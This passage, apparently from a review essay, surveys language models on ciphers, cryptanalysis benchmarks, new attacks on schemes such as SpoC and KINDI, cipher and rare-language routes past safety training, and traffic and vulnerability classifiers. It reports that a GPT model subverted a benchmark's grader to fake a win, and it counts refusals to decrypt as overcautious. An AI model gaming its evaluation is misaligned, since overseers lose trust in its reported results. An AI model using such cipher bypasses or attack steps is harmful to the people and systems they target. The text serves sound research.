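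Running code mattered as much as reading. When Shen and colleagues removed the tools for running and submitting programs, Qwen3-Max's score fell from 74% to 54%, about what it had achieved with searches alone. A smaller model that the researchers had trained specifically to write Cangjie did worse than the agent, solving 35%.

Cangjie is an easier case than Brainfuck because it has the functions, types and libraries of a conventional language. A model can apply most of what it has learned about programming and look up the differences. The new learning is also temporary, because it exists in the text of the session and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The model has to consult the manual again for the next problem.

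### Decrypting with a program

The same dispute applies to ciphers. With a Caesar shift of 7, "dog" becomes "kvn". One line of Python turns it back:

`"".join(chr((ord(c) - 97 - 7) % 26 + 97) for c in "kvn")`

The program numbers the letters from 0 to 25, subtracts 7, wraps round at the start of the alphabet and converts the results back to letters. To decode a shift of 13, the model only has to replace the 7 with 13. A rare shift is therefore no harder than a common one, and the program decodes unlikely words as accurately as likely ones. The model can still go wrong if it miscopies the ciphertext into the program or "corrects" an odd but accurate result afterwards.

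Suppose a model fails to decode shift-7 messages unaided but succeeds by writing this program. Someone who thinks the original test measured elicitation would say this refutes the claim that the model knows only a few familiar shifts, because it has stated the rule in a form that works for all of them. A critic of workarounds would reply that the model still can't read shift-7 text. Both can be right, since stating a rule and applying it reliably without help are different abilities. GPT-5.4 xhigh went further in June, when it solved all 80 problems in each of Whitespace, Befunge-98 and Shakespeare. One of the harder problems was a general Caesar cipher, so it must have written a working cipher program in all three languages.

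For other ciphers, a program can make decryption feasible. If the shift is unknown, it can try all 25 and pick out the one that gives English. Given an AES key, it can call a standard library, so the model doesn't have to write out the long calculation. Without the key, AES stays unreadable even if the model can run code.

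## Does success on unfamiliar inputs show understanding or recall?

Many published encryption schemes are weaker than AES and contain mistakes that a program can exploit. In July 2026, researchers from ETH Zurich, Anthropic and other institutions released *CryptanalysisBench*, which tests whether language models can find such mistakes. The models often succeeded, but success can mislead, as failure can, because a model may have remembered the attack from a paper in its training data instead of working it out.

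### Reading a message and breaking a cipher

A model decrypting a Caesar message without tools applies a known rule to one text and has to get every letter right itself. In cryptanalysis, the search for weaknesses in a cipher, the model instead has the scheme's full source code but no key. It has to find a procedure that works for any key, and it can use a program for the exact calculations.

Cryptographers define a successful attack with a security game. In one standard game, the attacker chooses two messages of equal length, and a challenger encrypts one at random with a secret key. The attacker may ask for encryptions of other messages and then has to say which of the two the challenger encrypted. Against a Caesar cipher, the attacker can choose "aaa" and "abc". Only the first encrypts to three identical letters, so the attacker wins every time without working out the shift. In other games,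 the attacker has to recover the key, forge a message that passes the recipient's authenticity check, or find two inputs for which a hash function (a program that condenses data into a short fingerprint) gives the same output.

Because the rules are exact, a computer can grade the attacks. The challenger and its keys run in one isolated environment, and the model works in another. The model submits an attack program, which the testers run against new secrets. In games with two possible answers, the program must win at least 17 of 20 rounds, which random guessing would achieve about 0.13% of the time. An earlier version of this check was not secure, and a GPT model took over the software that ran the games and set up a fake game that reported a win.

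### 191 schemes

Most of the 191 schemes were candidates in four competitions run by NIST, the US standards agency. Tier 1 contains 49 schemes with known practical attacks. Tier 2 contains the other 142, and the researchers found no published practical attack on 138 of them. The models tried to break each Tier 2 scheme at full strength and in three weakened versions.

Weakening a scheme by the right amount is hard. Full 128-bit AES has ten rounds, and the best known attacks take about 2^16 steps on a five-round version, 2^40 on six rounds and 2^99 on seven, so one more round can turn an easy problem into a hopeless one. Seven-round AES belongs to a separate challenge set, meant as a long-term target.

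Each model had two hours to develop an attack, and the attack program had two hours to run. The researchers ran every task twice and counted it as a break if either run succeeded.

| Model | Tier 1 schemes broken (of 49) | Tier 2 schemes broken at full strength | Tier 2 schemes broken in at least one version (of 142) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 32 (65%) | 4.4% | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36 (73%) | 5.9% | 37 |
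| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37 (76%) | 6.7% | 29 |
| GPT-5.5 | 37 (76%) | 7.4% | 31 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 42 (86%) | 8.9% | 61 |

The researchers couldn't test GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5, because those models' safeguards blocked the work.

### What the models actually broke

Together, the five models broke 14 of the Tier 2 schemes at full strength. These schemes had no known practical attack fast enough for Tier 1. A winning program shows that something in the code was exploitable, but not that the model produced new cryptanalysis, so the researchers sorted the wins by cause.

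| Cause | Meaning | Example | Full-strength schemes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design flaw | the scheme is insecure even when programmed as its designers intended | SpoC, KINDI | 2 |
| Specification gap | the description omits a safeguard, so a faithful program can be insecure | LIMA, DAGS | 2 |
| Code bug | the submitted program contradicts the description | a faulty routine in EMBLEM sets a public table of numbers to zero | 10 |
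| Scaling artefact | the weakening introduced a new flaw | a shortened loop in Twister never reads the end of the message | none, by definition |

Only the two design flaws are clearly discoveries about how the schemes work. Finding a code bug takes careful reading but is closer to ordinary software testing. In Tier 1, about 78% of each model's wins exploited the design.

SpoC encrypts a message and also lets the recipient check that nobody has altered it. It loads the key into a hidden internal state and scrambles that state with a permutation, a public mixing procedure that anyone can run backwards. The key is safe as long as nobody sees the whole state. However, the 128-bit version skips the first scrambling if both the message and the data sent with it are empty. The attack takes four steps:

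1. Ask for the encryption of an empty message.
2. Ask for the encryption of a message one block long.
3. Combine the two replies to get the entire state after a single scrambling.
4. Run the permutation backwards to recover the starting state, which contains the key.

Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 both found this attack, using the same two requests. The researchers know of no earlier publication of it. The models' agreement adds little evidence against recall, because both come from Anthropic and may share training data. Better evidence against recall is that the published attacks on SpoC were weaker and covered only reduced or smaller versions.

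KINDI is a method for agreeing on a shared key. In many such schemes, the recipient guards against attack by encrypting the decrypted result again and checking that it matches the ciphertext received. KINDI's designers left out this check to save time, and published a proof that only one ciphertext could lead to any given shared key. Mythos 5 found that slightly altered ciphertexts can lead to the same shared key. An attacker can send these, watch how the recipient reacts and gradually recover the secret key. A model that only repeated the published analysis would have called KINDI secure. However, the general type of attack is well known, so Mythos 5 recognised a familiar weakness in a scheme whose designers believed they had ruled it out.

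The prompt also told the models that each scheme could be broken efficiently, a hint that human reviewers don't get. This was probably false for many full-strength schemes, but it gave the models a reason to keep looking.

### Looking for signs of memory

Recall is a more plausible explanation for success in Tier 1, where attacks on nearly every scheme have been public for years. The researchers checked the models' working for signs of it. Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 immediately recognised FEAL-4, a textbook example of a weak cipher, and named the published attack. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 named no attack, but turned the cipher into equations and gave them to a general-purpose solver. Sonnet 5 remembered the attack but still used a solver, which shows that a model can recall an attack without depending on it.

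This evidence is harder to interpret because the prompt told the models not to recall solutions from training. On two tasks, Mythos 5 wrote that it "shouldn't recall the known attack but should analyze the code". A model following this instruction could present a remembered attack as its own derivation, so the written working may understate recall by an unknown amount.

The researchers also gave three models the published attack on each Tier 1 scheme. Opus 4.8 went from 36 wins to 45, Sonnet 5 from 37 to 40, and Mythos 5 from 42 to 44. The last two models may have gained little because they could already recall the attacks, or because they could work them out without help. On nearly half of the tasks solved with the attack available, the model never opened the document containing it. In one case, Sonnet 5 mistook the document for a leaked solution and deliberately avoided it.

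The experiment shows that knowing an attack is often not enough to carry it out. Even with the paper available, the models failed to build a working attack on SIKE, a scheme that had reached the fourth round of a NIST competition. Having the paper could also make a model do worse. On a signature scheme called pqsigRM, Sonnet 5 followed the published attack, which needs about 4,000 requests, and ran out of time. Without the paper, it had forged a signature in seconds by a simpler method.

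More time helped too. When Mythos 5 had 16 hours per task instead of two, it broke 47 of the 49 Tier 1 schemes, including SIKE after almost nine hours. It also solved 57 Tier 2 tasks that it had failed before. In about 49 of these, it had already found the weakness in the shorter run and lacked only the time to exploit it.

### An attack published after training

The best way to exclude recall is to test models on an attack that didn't exist when they were trained. In May 2026, cryptographers published a new attack on the core function of AIMer, a digital signature scheme that won a Korean competition. Every training cutoff the models' developers have disclosed is January 2026 or earlier.

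The core function combines a secret with a public number called an initialization vector, or IV. The attack applies when someone misuses the scheme by reusing a secret with many IVs. Each IV gives the attacker more equations about the secret, so the problem is harder with fewer IVs.

The paper describes two methods. The first, linearization, treats each product of unknowns as a new unknown, so standard algebra can solve the equations if there are enough of them. It needs about 109 IVs and 23 minutes. The second method is new and much more sophisticated. It takes less than a minute with 127 IVs, about an hour with 15, and about 33 hours with 11.

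The researchers tested six models with five different limits on the number of IVs. "Unlimited" means about 256 usable ones.

| Model | Unlimited | 150 | 25 | 15 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | lost | won | won | lost | lost |
| GPT-5.5 | won | lost | lost | lost | lost |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | won | lost | lost | lost | lost |
| GLM-5.2 | lost | lost | lost | lost | lost |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | lost | lost | lost | lost | lost |
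| Claude Mythos 5 | lost | won | won | lost | lost |

All six wins used a form of linearization, and no model reproduced the new method. At 150 and 25 IVs, the winners also combined pairs of equations so that the secret cancelled out. This trick, which is not in the May paper, reduces the number of IVs needed to about 24, far fewer than the paper's own linearization needs but still more than the new method needs. These wins are good evidence that the models applied a general technique to a new problem, since nobody had published this attack for them to remember.

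Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 won with 25 IVs but lost with an unlimited number. Extra IVs can't make the problem harder, because an attacker can ignore them, so the losses with unlimited IVs don't show that the models lacked the ability to win. Recall made Opus 4.7's result worse, because it remembered published estimates of the work needed to attack an earlier version of the function and gave up on the approach that Opus 4.8 used to win.

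The table gives only one outcome for each model and limit, which is too little to rank the models. A model with an even chance of winning at each of the first three limits would show a mix of wins and losses 75% of the time, so the mixed rows in the table could easily be luck. The longer runs of Mythos 5 give an idea of how large this variation is. With eight times as long to work, it lost 12 of the 119 Tier 2 tasks it had won before.

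The last two columns are also weaker evidence than they look. If each model had a 30% chance of winning with 15 IVs, there would still be about a 12% chance that all six lost. With 11 IVs, the published method takes 33 hours, while attack programs in the main benchmark had two hours. If the same limit applied here, even a model that knew the new method would have failed. None of the models found the new method in these runs, but that doesn't show they were unable to.

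### Knowledge, puzzles and proofs

An earlier generation of models had more uneven skills. *AICrypto* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models, mostly from 2025, on cryptography using multiple-choice questions, proofs, and "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which contestants exploit a deliberate weakness in a program to recover a hidden text.

| Task | Number | Best model | Human experts |
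|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 135 | 97.8% (o3) | 94.1% (best of three) |
| Proofs | 30 | 85.4% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 94.0% |
| Capture the flag | 150 | 56.0% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 81.2% |

The last two human scores are a high standard for comparison. They come from the five best students on each problem set and the ten best contestants in each competition, who were selected for doing well on those same problems.

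Some failures suggest that a model had learned the terminology without understanding the concept. Several models proposed a pseudorandom generator that outputs its input twice. A generator's output should be indistinguishable from a random string, but this one can be distinguished by checking whether its two halves match. In a challenge that combined RSA with rot-13, a model kept trying standard ways of factoring the large number and never examined the relationship that rot-13 created between the ciphertexts. Wang and colleagues call this an excessive reliance on pattern matching.

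They also checked for contamination. Official solutions to 85 of the challenges were online, and every model did worse on those than on the other 65. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, solved 47% of the first group and 68% of the second. Wang and colleagues conclude that contamination did not meaningfully raise the scores. But the first group may be harder, perhaps because organisers are more likely to publish solutions to hard challenges. Memory could then have raised scores on that group without closing the gap. A better check would compare challenges from each group that similar numbers of human teams had solved.

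### New attacks in 2026

Recall is a much less plausible explanation when a model produces a result that nobody had. In July 2026, Anthropic published an attack by Claude Mythos on HAWK, a signature scheme that was well on its way to becoming a standard. The attack roughly halves the scheme's security in bits, so breaking a 128-bit version would take about 2^64 steps instead of 2^128. The cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) points out in *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* that the attack contains no fundamentally new mathematics and extends well-known tools. It is still generalisation in the sense used here, because applying those tools to HAWK was new.

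*Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, November 2026) reports a result that is even harder to attribute to memory. Since 2011, the designers of Keccak, the design behind the SHA-3 hash standard, had offered a public challenge to find two messages that produce the same 160-bit output in a version reduced to six rounds. A team of AI agents found a pair. Earlier methods needed about 2^80 steps and the new one about 2^49, roughly two billion times fewer. Anyone can check the two messages in a fraction of a second, and they can't have been in the training data if nobody had found them.

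The agents produced 13 such results on weakened versions of Keccak and of hash functions built from AES, for less than $1,000 in model costs, not counting the computers that ran the attacks. People chose the targets and sometimes suggested a new way of looking at a problem when the agents got stuck, including on the Keccak challenge. Liu and colleagues found that models left to themselves tend to give up on an approach when a published paper reports that it fails, even if the paper ruled out only one version of it. They therefore had one agent challenge these conclusions, while others checked each claim without seeing the discussion. Opus 4.7's loss on AIMer is a similar case of published knowledge hindering a model.

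Anthropic's results of November 30 concern lattice cryptography, which relies on hard problems about grids of points in many dimensions and is meant to resist quantum computers. An internal Claude model found them, and a computer has checked the proofs step by step. The most prominent is a quantum attack on lattices with extra algebraic structure, the kind behind the current standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Its running time is roughly

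n^(c · log n) = 2^(c · (log n)²)

Here the logarithm is to base 2, *n* is the size of each structured component, and *c* stays constant if the number of components is fixed. Doubling *n* from 256 to 512 raises (log *n*)² from 64 to 81, so the exponent grows by about a quarter. With an ordinary exponential attack, the exponent would double.

This is a major theoretical advance but not a practical break. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of outside cryptographers, says that the standards keep *n* at 256 and add components for more security. At that size, the attack needs far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, and older attacks need much less computation. The group expects improvements, but it isn't clear whether they will ever make the standards easier to break. Other results in the same collection strengthen the case for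 lattices without the extra structure. CIRG recommends continuing the move to the new standards, at the highest security level each application can support. Chowdhary (2026), in *Anthropic's Lattice Findings*, reports that Amazon, Apple and OpenAI have joined the US National Security Agency in urging a fast move.

ChatGPT wrote *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) "with a lot of prompting" from the cryptographer Nigel Smart. It derived an attack on structured lattice problems from a key theorem in preprints it had been given. The note doesn't claim that the attack is practical. The model didn't have to recall the theorem, but the amount of prompting makes it difficult to say how much of the reasoning was its own.

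These discoveries show that models can do this kind of work, but measuring how often they succeed also requires counting the failed attempts. CIRG asks AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort went into each.

### One cryptographic ability or several?

A model that garbles a message in a rare Caesar shift could still find a flaw in SpoC that specialists had missed. Decrypting by hand depends on avoiding slips, while finding the flaw depended on noticing that one unusual input skips a step. A program could then do the rest and confirm the result.

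Even within cryptanalysis, a model can identify the right approach and fail to carry it out. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, repeatedly named the right weakness in Tier 1 schemes but produced working attacks on only nine of the 49. In *AICrypto*, GPT-4.1 followed the usual steps to decrypt a small RSA message but calculated the remainder of 44² divided by 187 as 65 instead of 66.

Models with more capacity for reasoning generally did better on all three parts of *AICrypto*, so the abilities are somewhat related, but a high score on one task doesn't imply a high score on another. The contrast between models' poor decryption and their success in finding new attacks also comes partly from comparing different generations. Most of the models that failed on the classical ciphers date from 2024, and those that broke SpoC date from 2026. None of these studies tested the same model on both decrypting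 rare ciphers by hand and breaking new schemes, so the size of the gap within a single current model is unknown.

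## What if abilities generalise further than safety training?

A model that can read ciphers and rare languages can also understand harmful requests written in them. Safety training may not cover all of these forms, because it uses far fewer and less varied examples than pretraining. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) named this problem mismatched generalisation and argued that safeguards should be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

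### Four cases

How a model responds to a request in an unfamiliar form depends on whether it understands the request and whether its safety training applies to that form.

| | Safety training applies | Safety training doesn't apply |
|---|---|---|
| **Model understands** | declines harmful requests, answers harmless ones | answers harmful requests too |
| **Model doesn't understand** | may decline a harmless message because it looks suspicious | gives a confused or irrelevant reply |

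Only the top right case is dangerous. There, the model can read a rare version of a cipher but its safety training doesn't extend to it, so the model answers harmful messages. A model in the bottom row may frustrate honest users, but it can't help with a harmful plan that it hasn't understood. Under-generalisation can therefore make a model safer or more dangerous, depending on whether its abilities or its safety training fail to generalise.

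The protection disappears as models improve. When a model learns to read a new form of input, it moves from the bottom row to the top. If nobody has extended its safety training to that form, it is then in the dangerous case.

In practice, each of these is a matter of degree. Let *u* be the probability that a model understands a harmful request in some form, and *r* the probability that it declines once it has understood. Then

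P(harmful answer) = u × (1 − r)

A model that understands 30% of such requests and declines half of those would answer 15%. A model that understands 90% and declines 95% of those would answer only 4.5%. But if the first model came to understand 90% with no change in its safety training, and still declined half of those, it would answer 45%.

### Decryption scores as a measure of exposure

Maskey and colleagues treat a high decryption score as a sign that a model is vulnerable to attack as well as capable, at least if it has had no safety training. They consider similarity scores more relevant to security than exact matches, because an attack may work even if the model only partly understands the encrypted text.

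However, all their texts were harmless, which they list as a limitation. A score on harmless text is evidence about *u* but not about *r*, so it can't show which of two models is safer. It is also an imperfect guide to *u*, since a better prompt might raise the score.

Similarity scores also compare letters rather than meaning. Gemini decoded "The discovery of CRISPR-Cas9 has revolutionized genetic engineering" as "the construction of blue box9 has revolutionized genetic engineering", which scored 0.70 even though the subject of the sentence was lost. Losing one word from a harmful request could turn it into a harmless question. It could also remove the word that would have made the model decline, while leaving the purpose clear from context. The warning about partial comprehension is reasonable, but we can't tell from the scores how often either happens.

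### Ciphers with harmful content

A companion study did include harmful texts. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, encrypted 78 harmless texts, 100 harmful instructions and the openings of 100 harmful answers, and asked five models to decrypt them. The table gives the average exact-match scores on the four simplest encryption methods for the three models that could read a fair number of messages.

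| Model | Harmless texts | Harmful instructions | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.18 |

Claude leads GPT-4o by 0.23 at decrypting harmless texts, which makes it look much more exposed. On harmful instructions, the lead shrinks to 0.04. A ranking based on harmless text would therefore have been misleading, even for the narrow task of decrypting harmful text.

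Maskey and colleagues attribute the lower scores on harmful text to safety training. If Claude declined harmful messages more often than harmless ones, it must have understood some of their content, so a low score here can be a sign of comprehension. But refusals probably don't explain the whole drop. A refusal shares almost no words with the original text, so it should lower BLEU, which measures shared runs of words, about as much as exact match. Claude's BLEU score fell by 0.17 and its exact match by 0.25, while GPT-4o mini's scores fell by 0.06 and 0.17 respectively. The rest of the drop seems to come from small errors. The models may have avoided certain words or just misread them. The harmless texts also covered different subjects and styles, which could have made them easier.

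The models only had to decrypt the messages, not act on them. The researchers therefore count a refusal to decrypt a harmful instruction as overcautious, since someone may have a good reason to find out what a message says. This also means the scores don't measure how often a model would have carried out the instructions.

The study's tests of extra safeguards on GPT-4o are more directly useful to developers. A filter that rejected statistically unusual input lowered the exact-match score on harmless messages from 0.48 to 0.26 and hardly distinguished them from harmful ones. Having GPT-4o check its own decrypted output worked much better. Its score on harmless messages stayed at 0.48, while its scores on harmful instructions and answers fell to 0.06 and 0.02, probably because the decrypted text was in ordinary English, where safety training is strongest.

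### Safety training across languages

Most of the recent evidence on mismatched generalisation comes from translation. This evidence is only indirectly relevant to ciphers, since even a rare language appears in pretraining as ordinary text with its own words and grammar.

Older, smaller models refuse far fewer harmful requests in languages that are rare on the web. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in 23 languages, grouped by their share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages with a share above 1%, 78.9% in the middle group, and 43.9% in languages below 0.1%. They refused only 9.8% of harmless requests in the rarest group. Gemma 2's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 94.5% in the most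 common group to 70.3% in the rarest, while Qwen2.5's fell from 85.6% to 28.8%. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026), a larger Qwen2.5 model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English and 92% in the worst of four other languages.

Larger models may be better at carrying their safety training over to other languages. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026), which covers 12 European languages, reports that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model kept strong safety behavior while smaller models struggled. But Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) compare newer open models in *How I Aligned Your Model* and show that size isn't the only factor. They produced versions of 200 harmful English requests in 60 languages, and also made harmless twins, which keep the sentence but replace the harmful parts.

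| Model | Unsafe answers, original English | Unsafe answers, translated | Harmless twins declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 31.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 4.6% |

Olmo's results fit the idea of mismatched generalisation well. It would have scored perfectly on an English-only test. Llama shows the reverse pattern, and Qwen has almost no gap. The translations also replaced some phrases, so differences in wording could account for part of these gaps.

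Llama is not the only exception. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Koyejo, 2026) analysed 1.9 million responses in ten languages from 61 configurations of closed models and found that 22 of the configurations were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages. One possible reason is that models understand harmful requests best in English. In the formula, a lower *u* in the other languages can outweigh a lower *r*.

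*Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026) reports much larger failures across ten widely used models and 78 low-resource languages. Depending on the model, an average of 21.9% to 44.4% of the requests it had handled safely in English got an unsafe answer in translation. Some of those requests might also have got an unsafe answer if repeated in English. Differences between language families were hard to separate from the effects of garbled translation, and nine of the ten models changed rank when Migone calculated the rate in other ways. The study is good evidence that failures occur in many languages, but it is not good evidence of which model is safest.

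Grading is another source of error. In the *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), government institutes from several countries tested two older open models in ten languages. Safety in every language was within about 10–15% of the English results. But the AI grader's ratings differed from human annotators' on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones, rates as large as the gap between languages or larger. The grader often passed answers that gave harmful information after a warning. The institutes used the human ratings for their safety results, whereas most larger studies rely on AI graders. Garbled and off-topic answers, which were more common in Farsi, Telugu and Swahili, also made safety hard to judge.

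Developers publish less detail about their own models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports harmless responses to 99.53% of harmful requests on the company's website and 94.67% without the standing instructions that the website adds. These figures combine results from seven languages. If each language had the same number of requests and all the failures were in one language, that language would have scored 96.7% on the website and 63% without the instructions. All seven languages are widely spoken, so the results provide little evidence about rare languages or ciphers.

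### Did the models learn only surface features?

If a model declines a request in English but answers it in translation, it may have learned to react to certain English phrases without learning a general concept of harm. That would be under-generalisation, but other explanations are possible.

Sometimes translation changes the request. Koyejo found that severe mistranslations, which native speakers confirmed, caused some of the most extreme gaps between languages. A model may also understand too little of a correct translation to recognise the harm.

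Another possibility is that the model detects the harm but still doesn't decline. Aziz and colleagues tested this by using examples in widely used languages to compute a harmfulness score from the models' internal activity. In most of the 23 languages, a random harmful request scored higher than a random harmless one more than 85% of the time, even where the model rarely declined. But harmful requests scored lower in rare languages. Suppose harmful requests average 8 in English and harmless ones 2, and the model declines above 6. If the averages in a rare language are 5 and 1, the two groups are still easy to tell apart, but the model answers most of the harmful requests.

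On this account, the model has learned something about harm that applies across languages, but what it has learned is too weakly linked to refusal. The evidence shows that the model has at least some such information. It doesn't show that the model understands why a request is harmful, because the score could partly reflect topics, such as weapons, that are more common in the harmful set.

The harmless twins from Neuwinger and colleagues are a stricter test, because each changes only a few words of a harmful sentence. Qwen3.5 gave unsafe answers to almost none of the harmful versions and declined only 3.5% of the twins, so it can't have been reacting to the form of the sentence alone. It could still have been reacting to particular harmful words in each language. GPT-OSS declined 31.8% of the twins, which looks more like a response to surface features. But human reviewers agreed with only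 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked, so some of those refusals may have been justified.

Neuwinger and colleagues also gave several models extra safety training in many languages. A smaller Olmo model's rate of unsafe answers fell from 21.5% to 2.9%, and the models improved almost as much in languages left out of the extra training. The varied examples had therefore taught them a rule that carried over, rather than just a list of phrases in the training languages, but this doesn't show that they had the general rule beforehand. After the extra training, the Olmo model also declined 19.8% of the harmless twins, up from 2.7%, and its score on a test of school mathematics fell from 83.0% to 76.2%.

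## How far can test scores be trusted in security work?

A test score measures how a model performs on inputs the tester chose, but an attacker can choose different ones. Olmo 3.1, for example, handled harmful requests safely in English but not always in translation, so its safety in use depends on which language the user chooses. Test scores have the same limitation for models that companies use for defense, such as those that classify network traffic or look for flaws in code.

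### Average accuracy and worst-case accuracy

Suppose a model sorts files into harmful and harmless. It gets 95% of familiar files right and 40% of unfamiliar ones, and 5% of the test files are unfamiliar. Its average accuracy is

0.95 × 95% + 0.05 × 40% = 92.25%

If an attacker sends only unfamiliar files, the filter classifies 40% of them correctly. If that rate holds for harmful files and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends three files has a 94% chance of getting at least one through.

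The average can also reward the wrong improvement. The table compares two ways of upgrading this filter.

| Filter | Familiar files | Unfamiliar files | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 40% | 92.3% |
| Better on familiar files | 98% | 40% | 95.1% |
| Better on unfamiliar files | 95% | 80% | 94.3% |

The upgrade with the higher average does nothing to stop this attacker.

The 40% is an average over many kinds of unfamiliar file, so an attacker who can experiment may find a kind on which the filter does even worse. But attackers have limited ways to disguise a file, because malware still has to run and a strange format may attract attention. The relevant measure is the filter's accuracy on the hardest inputs that an attacker can actually produce.

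### Classifying encrypted traffic

Network operators often want to know which website or app a connection belongs to, for instance to spot malware. Most web connections now use TLS, an encryption protocol. A connection, or flow, consists of many packets. Each packet has unencrypted headers, which contain addresses and other delivery information, and usually a payload, which is mostly encrypted.

Without the key, a payload properly encrypted with a cipher such as AES looks random to any feasible learner. A classifier that labels encrypted traffic accurately must therefore rely on headers, packet sizes, timing, the unencrypted start of the connection, or a leak between training and test data.

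Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested this on two well-known classifiers, ET-BERT and YaTC, which had to choose among ten websites. Given only the encrypted payload, ET-BERT got 12% right and YaTC 30%. Replacing the payload with random bytes changed neither model's average accuracy. Replacing every byte with the same value raised YaTC's to 39%, because the encrypted bytes had only been adding noise and the payload's length stood out more clearly without them.

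They also found that much of the "encrypted" traffic in popular test collections is not encrypted. In one collection of traffic from virtual private networks, 98.9% of the sessions counted as unencrypted. They checked for standard protocols such as TLS, so the true unencrypted share could be lower if some traffic was encrypted in other ways.

Developers had nevertheless reported accuracies of up to 98%. Zhao, Dettori and colleagues (2025), in *The Sweet Danger of Sugar*, traced these scores largely to how researchers divided their data. In earlier studies of single packets, researchers had split the packets at random, so packets from the same connection ended up in both training and test data. TCP, the protocol that delivers packets in order, numbers the data in each connection from a random starting point. If two training packets from a visit to one website have the numbers 3,201,000 and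 3,204,000, a test packet numbered 3,202,500 very probably comes from the same visit. A model can use these numbers to identify the website without learning anything about what its traffic looks like. In real use, every new connection starts from a new random number, so this method fails.

The table shows the percentage of single packets that each model matched to the correct website out of 120 possible sites. For the last column, the researchers kept the pretrained parameters fixed and trained only a small classifier on top, to test what the model had learned in pretraining.

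| Model | Connections shared between training and test | Connections kept apart | Kept apart, pretrained part fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ET-BERT | 97.4 | 28.0 | 10.9 |
| YaTC | 98.2 | 36.6 | 15.5 |
| NetMamba | 97.4 | 40.7 | 8.8 |
| TrafficFormer | 86.0 | 43.7 | 29.7 |
| netFound | 71.0 | 39.9 | 1.9 |
| Pcap-Encoder | 88.6 | 77.3 | 71.0 |

The two ways of splitting the data also seem to have differed in the balance of the training examples, so the leak may not explain the whole drop. A more direct experiment kept the leaky split but randomised the sequence numbers and timestamps. ET-BERT's score fell from 97.4% to 19.5% when only the test packets were changed, and to 52.2% when it also trained on packets without these clues. A copy of ET-BERT with no pretraining scored 97.1% on the original leaky test, so that test could not show whether pretraining had taught the model anything.

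Zhao and colleagues' own model, Pcap-Encoder, performed much better, but it relied heavily on server addresses. Its macro F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms and gives each website equal weight, fell from 63.7 to 13.0 when they hid the addresses, but by only 0.1 when they deleted the payload. An address is a reasonable clue for an operator counting visits to well-known websites, but a poor one for catching criminals, who can rent a new server.

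Performance also fell less when models classified whole connections, seeing several packets from each, than when they classified single packets. netFound identified 90.8% of connections correctly even when no connection appeared in both the training and test data. Its inputs include packet sizes and the time between packets, which encryption doesn't hide. It is therefore too broad to conclude that these models do poorly without shortcuts.

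Newer models have closed much of the gap that remained. In *Understanding Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Encrypted Traffic*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026) kept training and test connections separate and hid addresses and ports. Their model, AlignTraffic, still identified 90.4% of connections to the 120 websites. They then scrambled parts of the input to find out which ones the model relied on. Scrambling the payload of the first packet lowered accuracy to 61.1%, while scrambling the other four payloads lowered it only to 89.0%. The first packet contains the server's opening message, and AlignTraffic had learned real information about the websites from the unencrypted part of that message, not from the ciphertext.

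This success depends on information that an adversary may be able to hide. The Tor network adds further layers of encryption, and AlignTraffic's macro F1 score on Tor traffic was only 25.8, the best of the models tested. *ProtoTab* (2026) points out that a newer extension of TLS also encrypts identifying details in the browser's opening message. Low scores in these conditions may mean that little usable information is left, so they are weak evidence of poor learning.

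### Telling flawed code from repaired code

Unlike ciphertext, code usually contains the information a model needs to answer correctly. Suppose a program copies a user's name into a space of 64 characters without checking its length. A longer name can overwrite other data, which an attacker may be able to exploit. Adding one line that checks the length may fix the flaw. A model that understands the flaw should flag the original code but not the repaired version.

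*Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024) introduced PrimeVul, a collection of real C and C++ functions including many such pairs. *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* (2026) explains that earlier collections had wrong labels, duplicates and overlap between training and test data. PrimeVul removes duplicates and tests models on newer code than they were trained on. The two functions in each of its 435 test pairs share at least 80% of their text, according to *AEGIS* (2026). In 2024, GPT-4 judged both functions correctly in only 12.9% of pairs, even when it reasoned step by step.

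Flipping a coin for each function would get 25% of pairs right. A model that flags each function with probability *p*, regardless of its code, gets a share p(1 − p) of pairs right and gets both functions wrong in an equal share. A score below 25% can therefore result from giving the same answer most of the time, so it isn't enough to show that the model is worse than random guessing at telling the two functions apart.

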